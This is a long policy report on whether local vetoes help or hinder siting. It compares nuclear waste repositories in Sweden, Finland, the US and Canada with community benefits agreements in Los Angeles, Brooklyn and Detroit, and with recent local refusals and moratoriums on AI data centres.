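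Pettersson, who works for the Swedish regulator, calls the veto a strong incentive for the company to spend time building trust. The veto may also have improved the legal arrangements. Östhammar, which could refuse until just before the government decided, pressed for clarity about who would be responsible for the repository after closure. A 2020 amendment gave that responsibility to the state. Swedish municipalities can also claim up to 10 million kronor a year (about €1.2 million) from the national waste fund for information work, and environmental groups get money to scrutinize SKB's plans. Finland had no comparable funding, which may help explain why Eurajoki bargained over a care home and an ice rink.

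### The United States

In the late 1970s, federal officials promised states "consultation and concurrence", which meant the government would need a state's agreement before going ahead with a repository there. Energy officials told New Mexico that it could refuse the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository for plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons programme. But when Congress authorized WIPP in 1979, it told the energy department to negotiate an agreement on "consultation and cooperation" instead, and states lost the promised right to refuse.

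The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 gave the host state a limited veto over a repository for spent fuel. Once the president had recommended a site, the state had 60 days to object, and the objection stood unless both houses of Congress overrode it by simple majority. The state therefore needed allies in Congress, but members from other states had little reason to help, because blocking the site could have sent the repository to their own states.

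The Act called for one repository in the West and a later one, which most people expected to be in the East. By 1986 the western candidates were Deaf Smith County in Texas, Hanford in Washington and Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the energy department had suspended the eastern search. In December 1987 Congress dropped the Texas and Washington sites and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the House majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had two representatives and no nuclear power stations.

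Congress also offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object. Nevada refused the offer. When President George W. Bush recommended the site in 2002, Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed it. The House overrode him by 306 votes to 117 in May, and the Senate followed in July.

Nevada continued to oppose the project after its veto was overridden. The energy department applied for a construction licence in 2008. By then a Nevadan, Harry Reid, led the Senate majority. Barack Obama had promised to end the project, and in 2010 his administration tried to withdraw the application. Congress then stopped funding the work. The government had spent about $15 billion over nearly three decades. It has also paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to start collecting their spent fuel in 1998, as it had promised. The country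 has about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel and no permanent site for it, according to Joule Post.

Other states also obstructed federal plans without a binding veto. Utah blocked test drilling by denying permits for the overweight trucks that would carry the equipment, and the government abandoned a storage site in Tennessee after the state objected. But WIPP opened in 1999 even though New Mexico never received the veto it was promised. The nearby town of Carlsbad had supported the project for years. The American cases show that a government can build a repository without giving the state a veto if the people living nearest want it.

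### A refusal in Canada

In Canada, a refusal ended a repository project. Ontario Power Generation (OPG), a publicly owned electricity company, planned to bury low- and intermediate-level waste beside the Bruce nuclear power station on Lake Huron. The municipality of Kincardine agreed to host the repository in 2004, and a federal review panel supported it in 2015. But the land is in the traditional territory of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, which consists of two First Nations, and OPG had promised in 2013 not to build without the nation's support. Canadian law did not clearly require that support, so the nation's veto depended mainly on the company's promise.

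The nation's members voted against the repository by 1,058 to 170 on 31 January 2020. OPG kept its promise and withdrew its application that year, after working on the project for well over a decade. The waste stayed in storage at the Bruce site, near the people who had voted no. In 2023 the federal government accepted a plan under which another body, the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, will look for a willing host for the intermediate-level waste.

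That organization was already searching for a place for Canada's spent fuel. In 2010 it began inviting communities to volunteer, and 22 areas did. The last two were South Bruce, also in Saugeen Ojibway territory, and a site near Ignace, a small town in north-western Ontario. The organization required agreement from both the municipality and the First Nation. Ignace's council agreed in July 2024, and the offer included C$170 million in benefits over about 80 years. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed in November to let detailed site studies proceed, and the organization chose that site ten days later.

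Canada found a site for its most dangerous waste less than five years after losing one for less dangerous waste. The search was already under way before the Saugeen vote, so the vote didn't cause this, but it showed other communities that a refusal would be respected. The choice of the site near Ignace isn't final. The project still needs federal approval and further consent from Wabigoon Lake, and nearby Eagle Lake First Nation has challenged the selection in court, arguing that the site is on its territory too.

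### A review of 39 attempts

People choose famous cases like these to make a point. *Nuclear Waste Facility Siting; 40 Years of Experience* (Voss, Newman and Nagtzaam, 2016) covers a wider set of 39 attempts in democracies to find a site for storing or burying radioactive waste. It counts 13 successes, 18 failures and 8 continuing efforts.

The paper aims to identify common factors but does not compare the cases factor by factor or define success. The 13 cases it counts as successes include both open facilities and ones that had only been approved. They also vary widely in type, from low-level waste dumps to storage halls, and only Finland's is a repository for spent fuel. The paper classes Yucca Mountain as continuing, although its text calls the project a political failure.

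The descriptions allow a rough tally. In seven of the 31 finished attempts, some local group had volunteered or the host could withdraw. Four of these seven succeeded (57%), compared with nine of the other 24 (38%). The four were the Finnish repository, a South Korean site that almost 90% of voters approved, a Spanish storage site and WIPP. One of the three failures was at Muckaty in Australia, where the Northern Land Council had nominated land on behalf of one clan and other traditional owners objected.

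The difference is too small to mean much with so few cases, and it shrank when Spain dropped its storage site in 2023, which lowered the first figure to 43%. The failures also aren't independent, because Congress ended the Texas and Washington projects in a single vote. But the case for consent looks stronger if Sweden's two early successes, which were in towns that accepted them, move to the first group. That group then has five successes out of nine, even without Spain, against seven out of 22 in the other. The review is therefore weak evidence for a local veto and no evidence against one.

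### Whether the right to refuse made agreement easier

If a veto simply made siting faster, the United States should have been slowest to choose a place. It was the quickest.

| | Search began | Site chosen | Years | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1982 | 1987 | 5 | No funding since about 2010 |
| Canada (spent fuel) | 2010 | 2024 | 14 | Under study |
| Finland | 1983 | 2000 | 17 | Licensed, not yet operating |
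| Sweden | 1992, after an earlier failure | 2009 | 17 | Under construction |

Congress could choose quickly because it didn't need anyone in Nevada to agree, but it couldn't keep Nevadans from fighting the project for the next twenty years. A veto makes the developer face such opposition at the start, when it would lose little by leaving. SKB learned within about two years that Storuman would not accept the repository, before it had drilled any holes there.

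The host towns' nuclear history is the most serious rival explanation. Sweden is a useful comparison because SKB tried both approaches in places with a nuclear history and in places without one.

| | SKB chose the place (until 1985) | SKB asked for volunteers or invited municipalities (from 1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with nuclear facilities | Oskarshamn and Östhammar accepted other waste facilities | Both accepted studies, and Östhammar the repository; Varberg refused |
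| Other municipalities | Protests at most drilling sites | Storuman and Malå refused |

The results depended much more on the kind of town than on the approach. Arne Kaijser, a historian of technology, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Lessons from Nuclear Waste Siting* (2022) that SKB succeeded only where many people already worked in the industry and trusted it. But the early facilities were easier to accept because one was for temporary storage and the other for less dangerous waste. Canada also has exceptions to the pattern, since Ignace agreed despite having no reactors and the Saugeen Ojibway Nation refused after living beside reactors for half a century.

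Payments are harder to separate from the veto. Nevada was offered money and refused it, so money alone is not enough. In Finland and Sweden the companies offered money partly because they needed the council's vote, so the payments were partly a way in which the veto produced agreement. They also went to places that already depended on the nuclear industry. In *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, MKG, an environmental group that scrutinizes SKB, describes Östhammar as heavily reliant on nuclear jobs. A municipality in that position can legally refuse but may feel too dependent on the industry to do so.

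Trust in the state probably mattered in Finland, where Kaijser also saw less opposition and stronger government backing. But Finns resisted in the 1980s, when TVO gave local politicians very short notice of its plans, and that resistance led the company to start negotiating. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had also frightened people, so TVO's conduct was only part of the problem. New rules on exports and imports, and the prospect of losing tax revenue, better explain why Eurajoki lifted its ban in 1994 than the veto alone, since the municipality had the same veto in 1993, when it kept the ban.

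The last rival explanation is that the neighbours had no veto. Eurajoki's six neighbouring municipalities could only submit statements. Without neighbour vetoes, a developer that can build anywhere needs only one town to agree. If it approaches 20 towns and each independently has a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Now suppose each town has six neighbours that can also refuse, and each neighbour independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that a given town and all its neighbours agree is 2.6%, and the chance of finding a site among the 20 falls to 41%.

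Nuclear waste projects have failed even where the proposed host wanted to proceed. In 2013 Copeland, the English district that includes the Sellafield nuclear site, voted to continue the search for a repository, but Cumbria County Council voted no and ended the search. In Utah, a Native American tribe wanted to host a store for spent fuel, and federal regulators licensed it. The Department of the Interior then blocked the land and rail arrangements, and the state opposed the project throughout. At Yucca Mountain, too, officials in the host county supported finishing the licence review. If only that county had held a veto, as in the Finnish model, it might have consented, but the rest of Nevada, including Las Vegas about 100 miles away, would have had no formal power to refuse.

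## Community benefits agreements in Los Angeles and New York

In a community benefits agreement, local groups promise to support a development, or at least not to oppose it, in return for jobs, housing, parks or money. Nevada refused a similar trade, federal money in exchange for its right to object to a nuclear waste repository. *Community Benefits Agreements* (Been, 2010) dates the first major agreement to Los Angeles in 2001. Scores have followed, mostly for stadiums and other large city projects, and data centre developers now offer them too.

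The groups that sign community benefits agreements have no legal veto. Their power comes from being able to delay a developer's project. They can sue over the environmental review, fill a public hearing with opponents, or lobby the politicians who vote on zoning and subsidies. Developers and their lenders are unlikely to spend much until the deadline for lawsuits has passed, so a group can cost them a lot of money without winning in court.

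A real veto for neighbours would be hard to create under American law. In 1928 the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that allowed a home for children or elderly people only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property consented. Been thinks the few cases on the subject suggest that such rules are unconstitutional when neighbours can refuse for any reason, at least if the proposed use isn't noxious.

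Cities can't demand whatever benefits they want in exchange for a permit. Under Supreme Court rulings from 1987 and 1994, a benefit must relate to the harm the project would do and be roughly proportional to it. A private contract may avoid these limits, which is part of its appeal to officials. But Been warns that if officials in effect require the contract, a court might apply the limits anyway.

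### Los Angeles: the model agreement

In May 2000 the owners of the Staples Center, an arena in downtown Los Angeles, announced plans for a hotel, shops, offices and housing next to it. The site lay among some of the city's poorest neighbourhoods. Community groups and unions formed a coalition that at its largest included 29 organizations and about 300 residents. The coalition could threaten to sue under California's environmental review law. The developer, Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG), was also in a hurry, because the mayor and several council members who supported the project were about to reach their term limits.

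The coalition sent experienced negotiators and lawyers, and the two sides reached a deal after five months. Under a separate contract, coalition members had to give up certain legal claims and support the project, for example by testifying at public hearings. In return, they could enforce AEG's promises in court without waiting for the city to act, and the promises bound anyone who later bought land from AEG. Three months after the signing, the city council approved the project and wrote the agreement into the city's own contract with AEG. The city later provided an estimated $82 million in subsidies.

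Some coalition members wanted a complete rethink of the project instead of this trade, while the president of the hotel workers' union was wary of delaying a project that would bring many permanent union jobs. The rethink never happened, and the developer did not adopt most of the coalition's environmental proposals.

Marantz (2015), in *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?*, checked what became of the promises, using public records and interviews with thirty people.

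| Promise in 2001 | Binding? | What Marantz found |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of permanent jobs pay a living wage | No | Met by 2013, according to AEG; earlier years unknown |
| Half of job openings go to target groups, such as poor residents living within three miles | No | Unknown, because nobody could produce the hiring reports |
| AEG reports on wages every year | Yes | No report until 2014 |
| One affordable home for every five homes in the project | Yes | Developers contributed to enough homes, but most were in a dormitory |
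| $650,000 in interest-free loans for affordable housing | Yes | AEG made the loans |
| $1 million for parks and recreation, with the work finished in five years | Yes | AEG paid, but one of the two projects finished almost six years late |

AEG's first wage report reached the city on the day Marantz emailed its lawyer to ask for one. AEG had to pay up to $100,000 for a non-profit organization to handle the hiring reports. Marantz repeatedly asked the organization for them, and also asked AEG and the city clerk. The coalition could enforce its contract in court, but it seems to have assigned nobody to check for missing reports.

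Even where the developers kept a promise, the agreement may not have been the reason. The city already had a living wage law that probably covered many of the employers. Any job under a union contract counted as a living wage job whatever it paid, and tenants such as a law firm would have paid well anyway. AEG also had to let the coalition meet prospective tenants, but an AEG executive said these meetings did not affect which tenants it chose.

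The housing promise weakened because the agreement required developers to "develop or cause to be developed" the affordable homes but did not define "cause to be developed". In 2005, after AEG had sold some of the land, the city limited the developers' future contributions to $40,000 per home. Marantz estimates that they paid about $13.2 million towards 366 homes, roughly a tenth of the cost. Public programmes and banks paid most of the rest.

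One of the new developers met its share by supporting 200 dormitory units for young people on a job training programme. A lawyer for the coalition objected that the agreement gave priority to housing suitable for families. The coalition then agreed not to press its case against that developer in exchange for contributions to a community land trust, with AEG and the developer's parent company giving $200,000 each. In 2001, the coalition had similarly dropped its opposition to the project itself in exchange for benefits.

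Metropolitan Lofts, a building one block away with no benefits agreement, offers a rough comparison. Its public financing required at least a fifth of its 264 homes to go to tenants even poorer than those the agreement targeted. None of its apartments had three or four bedrooms, but some of the homes AEG supported did. The agreement may therefore have produced larger homes for poor families, even if it did not produce more homes.

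The parks money may not have been extra spending either, since AEG could ask the city to deduct it from the park fees that developers owe, and the coalition had promised to support the request. Some members didn't mind, and one of their lawyers told Marantz that they wanted money they could control rather than fees that went into a city account. City auditors had found that the parks department was slow to spend such fees, so directing the money to particular poor neighbourhoods was a gain even if the total didn't rise.

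Marantz chose a favourable case, because the coalition had followed nearly all the advice that advocates give. The agreement was also arguably the first of its kind, and later coalitions could learn from its mistakes. The study doesn't measure what the campaign did for the groups themselves. Supporters see the campaign as one step towards the city's 2015 decision to raise its minimum wage to $15. That increase would be worth far more to workers than the agreement was, but nobody can say how much the campaign contributed to it.

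### Brooklyn: a developer chooses its partners

Forest City Ratner, the developer of Atlantic Yards in Brooklyn, proposed a benefits agreement itself. It had announced in December 2003 that it would build a basketball arena, offices and housing on 21 acres, and the plan immediately met opposition. Eight organizations signed the agreement in June 2005, with Mayor Michael Bloomberg as a witness, but more than fifty groups opposed the project. Accounts differ on whether the developer shut opponents out of the talks or they refused to attend.

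Only two of the eight signatories had existed as legal entities before the negotiations. A third, Brooklyn United for Innovative Local Development (BUILD), incorporated days before it announced its support. Been reports that soon after the signing, the developer gave BUILD $100,000, an office, computers and furniture. The developer later gave BUILD more money and paid other signatories.

A payment to a signatory isn't necessarily corrupt, because an organization needs staff to run a job scheme, and AEG agreed to fund one in Los Angeles too. But the Los Angeles coalition could have sued, whereas BUILD was too new to have much power to delay the project, so Forest City Ratner was probably paying for the appearance of local support. Opponents who had not signed could still sue, and their lawsuits helped delay the start of construction until 2010.

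The terms were also weaker than in Los Angeles. The developer promised to "work" towards creating a high school and to make "good faith efforts" on hiring. It could pay $500,000 instead of providing a training programme. The affordable housing depended on public subsidies, and the city's housing department had not said whether it would provide them.

The arena opened in 2012. BUILD closed the same year, after several people from its training programme sued, saying they had been promised union construction jobs. Norman Oder, a journalist who has followed the project since 2005, reports that the developer never hired the independent monitor the agreement called for. By May 2025 the project had 1,374 of its 2,250 promised affordable apartments.

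The May 2025 deadline for all the apartments came from a 2014 settlement, not from the benefits agreement. Another coalition, BrooklynSpeaks, won the settlement by threatening to sue under fair housing law. The settlement also set a penalty of $2,000 a month for each missing apartment, or about $1.75 million a month for the 876 that were missing. The state did not start collecting the money when the deadline passed. BrooklynSpeaks still got a firmer promise on housing than the eight signatories of the benefits agreement had, because it had kept the power to sue and used it nine years after they signed.

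### Columbia University in West Harlem

Columbia University negotiated over its 17-acre Manhattanville campus with a development corporation that was supposed to represent the whole neighbourhood. The local community board had helped to set up the corporation for these negotiations, and the corporation's board included representatives of elected politicians. Three members resigned in late 2007, complaining that politicians had too much influence.

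The corporation and the university announced their deal on 19 December 2007, the day the city council approved the $7 billion expansion. Been cites it as one of several agreements that appeared just before a crucial vote. The groups have the most leverage then, because the developer badly wants the vote to go well, but other residents have no time to read the terms.

The deal was worth $150 million on paper. About half of that was a $76 million fund whose uses the corporation would decide later. The two sides did not sign the full contract until May 2009. In 2011, after complaints that the corporation had little to show for the money it had received, the state attorney general began to investigate how it was run. A reorganized body later took over the fund.

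Vague terms caused a different problem in Columbia's agreement than in Brooklyn. Columbia could meet much of its obligation by paying money, so the dispute over the fund was mostly between residents and the organization that had signed the agreement on their behalf.

### Who may sign for a community

Been's main objection to the agreements is that residents can't vote out the leaders of a coalition, as they can a council member who approves a bad project. A developer can pick the groups that will settle for least, and communities rarely, if ever, vote on the terms. Negotiators may also be inexperienced, or belong to groups that stand to gain from a particular clause.

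Been also worries about how these agreements affect people outside the neighbourhood. A developer can give only a limited amount, so benefits for the project's neighbours may come out of what the city would have spent in poorer districts that attract no development. Politicians can also use an agreement as cover for approving a project that most of their constituents dislike. Been therefore advises cities to ignore these agreements when they decide on zoning and permits, unless the negotiations were open, the negotiators were representative and the city can enforce the terms itself.

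Defenders reply that the official process often represents residents badly. New York's community boards can only advise and have few resources, and members whose views displease the borough president risk losing their seats. Projects under state control, such as Atlantic Yards, can bypass much of the city's process. Defenders can add that elected officials still have to approve the project, so an agreement gives residents an additional say without taking the decision from the council.

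That reply is convincing for a broad coalition like the one in Los Angeles but much less so for BUILD. Laura Wolf-Powers, a planning scholar, reviewed the early agreements in *Community Benefits Agreements and Local Government* (2010) and also found that a lot depended on local conditions, including the demand for development, rivalry among community groups, union interests and the role of the city government.

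To help enforce these agreements, a widely used guide by Julian Gross, Greg LeRoy and Madeline Janis-Aparicio recommends requiring public reports, binding later owners to the promises, and copying the terms into the city's own contract. The Los Angeles agreement did all three, but its reports still went missing.

### Detroit makes the bargaining compulsory

In 2016, Detroit voters approved an ordinance that requires developers to discuss benefits with residents. According to WRI, an environmental research institute, the ordinance covers projects worth at least $75 million that receive at least $1 million in city support. Tying the requirement to subsidies avoids most of the legal doubts that Been raises, because a city has wide freedom to attach conditions to its own money.

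Detroit's city planners draw an "impact area" around the project, and nine people from the area form a neighbourhood advisory council (NAC). The council lists the project's likely effects and suggests remedies, and the developer responds. The city and the developer then write the agreement "with the NAC's support", according to City of Detroit (2025) slides. Residents elect only two of the nine members, according to *Community Benefits Ordinance and NAC Responsibilities*, a guide by the campaign group Detroit People's Platform.

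Under Detroit's law, residents have an advisory role, as University of Michigan (2018) researchers point out. A rival proposal from community groups would have required a binding contract between the developer and the community. WDET's *Detroit’s Community Benefits Ordinance Yields Hours of Dialogue* reports that in an early case, five of the nine advisers on two downtown projects, Book Tower and Monroe Block, told the city council that the developer's response was unsatisfactory. Both projects still got their agreements. The law therefore guarantees residents a negotiation but gives them little leverage beyond the possibility that the city council will listen to them.

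The city keeps better records than Los Angeles did. *Community Benefits Ordinance Biannual Report* (Zander, 2025) lists 620 promises across 15 developments. Developers had completed 254 (41%), while 236 were on track, 126 had not started and four were off track. Four developments accounted for 179 of the completed promises. At the other eleven, developers had completed 75 of 424 (18%).

These numbers count promises without measuring their value, and "not started" can hide significant delays. The $1.5 billion District Detroit project had what Outlier Media described in 2023 as the largest benefits deal in the city's history. By December 2025, half of its 100 promises had not started. At another development, none of the 26 promises from 2019 had started. All four off-track promises belonged to the redevelopment of the Herman Kiefer hospital. Scott Benson, the council member who championed the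 ordinance, had called that project a success after the ordinance's first year, according to WDET's *Was the First Year of Detroit’s Community Benefits Ordinance Successful?*.

The benefits can also be small compared with the subsidy. Detroit City FC sought $88 million in tax incentives for a new soccer stadium and promised community organizations $1.2 million over 12 years, WRIF (2025) reports. It also offered a $17 minimum wage, neutrality towards unions, free tickets and a small pitch for children. Sheila Cockrel, an advisory council member who voted no, asked how many homes $100,000 a year could repair and called the deal "well-meaning tokenism", according to BridgeDetroit.

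The largest recent case, the $2.2 billion redevelopment of Detroit's Renaissance Center, went more smoothly. On 5 November 2026, eight of the project's nine advisers signed a letter supporting its benefits agreement, according to CBS News' *Detroit's Renaissance Center development plan funding moves forward* (2026). The city council delayed its vote by a week to get more answers from the developers, then approved about $473 million in tax incentives by 7-2 on 24 November. The two opponents said the deal offered Detroiters too little and had moved too fast (Snow, 2026, *Detroit moves closer to $2.2B redevelopment of iconic Renaissance Center*).

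*Detroit's Community Benefits Ordinance*, a 2024 working paper based on interviews and a review of documents, concludes that the law has started to put residents on a more equal footing with developers by including them in negotiations. It also recommends giving residents more resources to negotiate and stronger ways to enforce the results. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers offer more than they would without the law. Researchers could test this by comparing subsidized projects just above and just below the $75 million threshold.

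### Selling the power to block

Suppose a lawsuit can't stop a project but would delay it by a year and cost the developer $10 million. The developer should be willing to pay a coalition up to $10 million to drop the suit, whether the project would do residents $2 million or $50 million in harm. In the first case, residents could come out $8 million ahead. In the second, they would lose at least $40 million but would still be better off signing, since refusing would only delay the full loss by a year. With a real veto, they could have refused anything below $50 million. The price of a benefits agreement therefore depends on how much delay the signatories can cause, which may have little to do with how much the project hurts them.

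The sale still has advantages. The project goes ahead, which matters if the city needs the homes or jobs, and some of the gain goes to people who would otherwise have had only noise and higher rents. Los Angeles residents got park improvements and some large apartments that they probably would not have won through a lawsuit over the environmental review.

The losses fall mostly on people who wanted something other than what the negotiators secured. In Los Angeles, coalition members who hoped for a different project couldn't exchange their share of the benefits for clean air. Australia's Northern Territory prevents part of this problem by forbidding payment for consent itself. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation addressed the question of who may sign by letting its members vote on the waste repository. A vote on a benefits agreement would make it harder for a developer to create its own negotiating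 partners, but a majority could still trade away the interests of the few households closest to the site.

The timing problem is easier to fix, because a city can withhold permits long after a coalition's deadline to sue has passed. The coalition has to use its threat to sue before that deadline, so it gives up most of its power before the developer has built anything. Los Angeles's first contract with AEG allowed no more than 250 ordinary homes until at least 40 affordable ones existed. This gave AEG a reason to get affordable homes built even if they were expensive, until the city agreed in 2005 to accept $40,000 in place of each one.

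## Local refusals of data centres

An American town can often stop a data centre by refusing to rezone the land, whereas the Los Angeles coalition could only threaten to delay a developer. Data centres are buildings full of computers, and the largest are used to train and run AI models. Local refusals influence where companies build data centres, but have so far had little effect on how much they build.

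### How a town can say no

Elected officials hold most of the power to refuse a data centre, though in some places residents can vote on a project themselves. Their options depend on which approvals the developer still needs.

| Lever | Who decides | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning vote | Town or county council | Keeps farmland or housing land from becoming an industrial site | Useless where the zoning already allows data centres |
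| Special permit | Council or planning board | Refuses a use that the zoning allows only case by case | Needs evidence that the project fails written standards |
| Moratorium | Council or state | Pauses new applications or permits | Usually spares projects that already have approval |
| Referendum | Voters | Reverses a rezoning, or requires a public vote on future projects | Not available everywhere |
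| Utility approval | State regulator or local utility | Withholds power or water | Residents can usually only comment |
| Lawsuit | Court | Cancels an approval that broke the rules | Slow, and the council can often vote again properly |

Opponents can still challenge a data centre in court after a council has approved it. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres in Prince William County, because the county had not given proper public notice.

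Moratoriums have spread fastest. Governments passed 173 in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, according to a survey by Michael Bommarito cited in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Some came before any developer had applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. (Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, belongs to the AI security firm 10a Labs.) In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026).

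Amsterdam's and Oakland's councils heard about a project after staff had spent years on it. A town that passes an early moratorium avoids this problem, but it also refuses before it has seen an offer, so it may turn away a project that residents would have accepted on good terms.

### What residents object to

Residents most often mention higher electricity bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), said of the cost of grid upgrades, "It doesn't go to the developer." Her worry is reasonable, because utilities usually recover the cost of new lines and power stations from all their customers. Whether households pay more depends on the rates state regulators set. A data centre that pays for its own connection and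 a share of the existing grid could lower other people's bills.

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. Closed-loop systems reuse water, but critics argue that even these can strain local supplies at very large sites, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Cooling fans and backup generators cause most of the noise from data centres.

Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may not know who will use a site or how much water it needs. Amazon Web Services and Google have started to drop these agreements, according to Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen's analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026).

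### Tucson: refused, then redesigned

In Tucson, Arizona, a unanimous refusal changed a data centre's design but not its location. Beale Infrastructure wanted to build a $3.6 billion complex, Project Blue, on 290 acres just outside the city. In June 2025 Pima County's supervisors voted 3-2 to sell the company the land and rezone it. The plan also needed Tucson to annex the site so that the city could supply water for cooling. Officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the public learned that the intended user was Amazon Web Services only after reporters obtained a county document.

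Large crowds came to public meetings, mostly to object, and many people were worried about water in a desert city. On 6 August the city council voted 7-0 against annexation.

But the county's rezoning still stood. Beale proposed a new plan for the same land, using air cooling instead of the city's water, and Arizona's utility regulator approved the power agreement in December 2025. Tucson's council had protected the city's water, the part of the project it controlled, but air cooling usually uses more electricity, and the city lost the chance to attach conditions to annexation. Councillors in Eurajoki, Finland, had feared something similar when they heard that the waste repository might be built just across the municipal boundary.

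### Saline Township: refused, sued, settled

Saline Township is a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In September 2025 its board voted 4-1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre that the developer Related Digital wanted to build. The company and the landowners sued within days. They argued that the township had broken Michigan law, which in some circumstances forbids a township to exclude a legitimate use of land.

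The township settled the following month and let the project go ahead. In return, Related Digital promised about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and a community fund. It also accepted noise limits and agreed to use closed-loop cooling. At the end of October, OpenAI and Oracle announced that the site would be part of Stargate, their programme of giant data centres. In December, state regulators approved contracts to supply the site with 1.4 gigawatts, without holding the full hearing the attorney general had wanted.

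The payments come to about 0.2% of the investment, which the developer put at about $7 billion. Unlike in Los Angeles, the developer was the one that sued, so the township's board had to consider what a long case would cost, and a small town's veto is worth less if the town can't afford to defend it.

### How much capacity refusals have cost

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Data Center Watch counted another 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. If no project appears in both quarters, the total for the half-year is about $198 billion. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). A few huge projects can dominate such figures.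 In the second quarter of 2025, 20 projects accounted for about $100 billion, according to S&P Global.

Data Center Watch sells its project-level data and doesn't explain in its free summary how it values a project or how long a delay must last to count. Its first report separated blocked projects from delayed ones, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years, so 28% of the total was blocked. If the same share applied to the first half of 2026, about $56 billion was blocked and the rest could still go ahead.

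The effect looks much smaller in gigawatts of electricity, the usual measure of a data centre's size. SemiAnalysis checked each project in areas with moratoriums. In October 2026 it expected delays to only three, or about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned there, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expected to open nationwide in 2027. Most of the other projects were already protected from the moratorium or wouldn't need the affected permit until it ended.

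The two counts are compatible because they measure different things. Data Center Watch includes every kind of local opposition, while SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoriums and left out a statewide permit freeze in Texas. SemiAnalysis also excludes projects it considers unlikely to happen. Large users have asked for more than a terawatt of grid connections, and SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority of these requests highly speculative, so a billion-dollar project that a town blocks may never have had the money to start.

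Local opposition is one of several causes of delay. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the 140 data centre projects due that year would open late or not at all. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports that limited power and shortages of grid equipment were also causes.

Local refusals have probably reduced data centre capacity in the United States only slightly up to 2027. About three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 states with the most is already under construction. The effect on 2028 is less certain, because construction has not started on most of the 62 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add that year.

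### Where refused projects go

None of these totals shows how many of the blocked projects moved elsewhere. Project Blue stayed where it was. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, but said it would look for another in the area, and it was already building a larger campus a few miles away. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that the money for a refused data centre goes to another place. Iceotope sells cooling equipment and has an interest in the answer, but the argument is plausible, since a company that needs computers for AI still needs them after one town refuses.

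If a refused data centre is built elsewhere, the harm moves to the next town, which may have weaker rules or need the tax revenue more. Some companies may instead avoid new sites. Hess (2026) reports in *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* that after the midterms, Nvidia turned towards refitting small existing facilities, while OpenAI pledged to prevent its projects from straining local resources. Reusing a building may avoid a rezoning vote, but it can't easily replace a campus that uses a gigawatt.

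### States and the federal government

A state freeze is more powerful than a town's refusal because it blocks many possible sites at once. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused environmental permits for larger data centres, which delayed nearly a gigawatt of projects. In October Oregon extended an earlier freeze to cover air and water permits until July 2027.

Texas matters most because it accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting for grid connections, and in September the state froze environmental permits. He then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a complete pause. Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues estimated that a freeze held until new laws took effect could last almost a year. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center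 Election?* (2026) cites an estimate that her pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts. That is more than four times what SemiAnalysis expects Texas to add in 2028, so it must include many projects that are years away or may never be built. Heatmap also doubts that data centres changed many votes.

Some states have tried to limit local control. A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties and towns from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centres that the state has certified. In June 2026 San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centres through zoning, and state senator Paul Bettencourt promised to challenge the ban (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). But *Federalism will save the data centers* (Reason, 2026) predicts that few states will overrule their towns, because data centres have become so unpopular that governors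 are restricting them too.

President Donald Trump still supports data centres. His July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), speeds up federal permits and offers federal land but doesn't cancel local zoning. Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, argues that Trump already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums. Congress could also limit local refusals by statute, as it did for mobile phone masts. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left zoning for masts to local governments but barred them from shutting out mobile service altogether or refusing a mast over radio emissions that meet federal limits.

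Supporters of an override argue that the whole country benefits from leading in AI, while each town considers only the local drawbacks. This argument is weak against a single town's refusal if the developer can easily build elsewhere, but stronger against a long freeze in Texas. Defenders of local control reply that residents bear the noise and the strain on water and power, and that an override without compensation would leave them with these burdens and no bargaining power.

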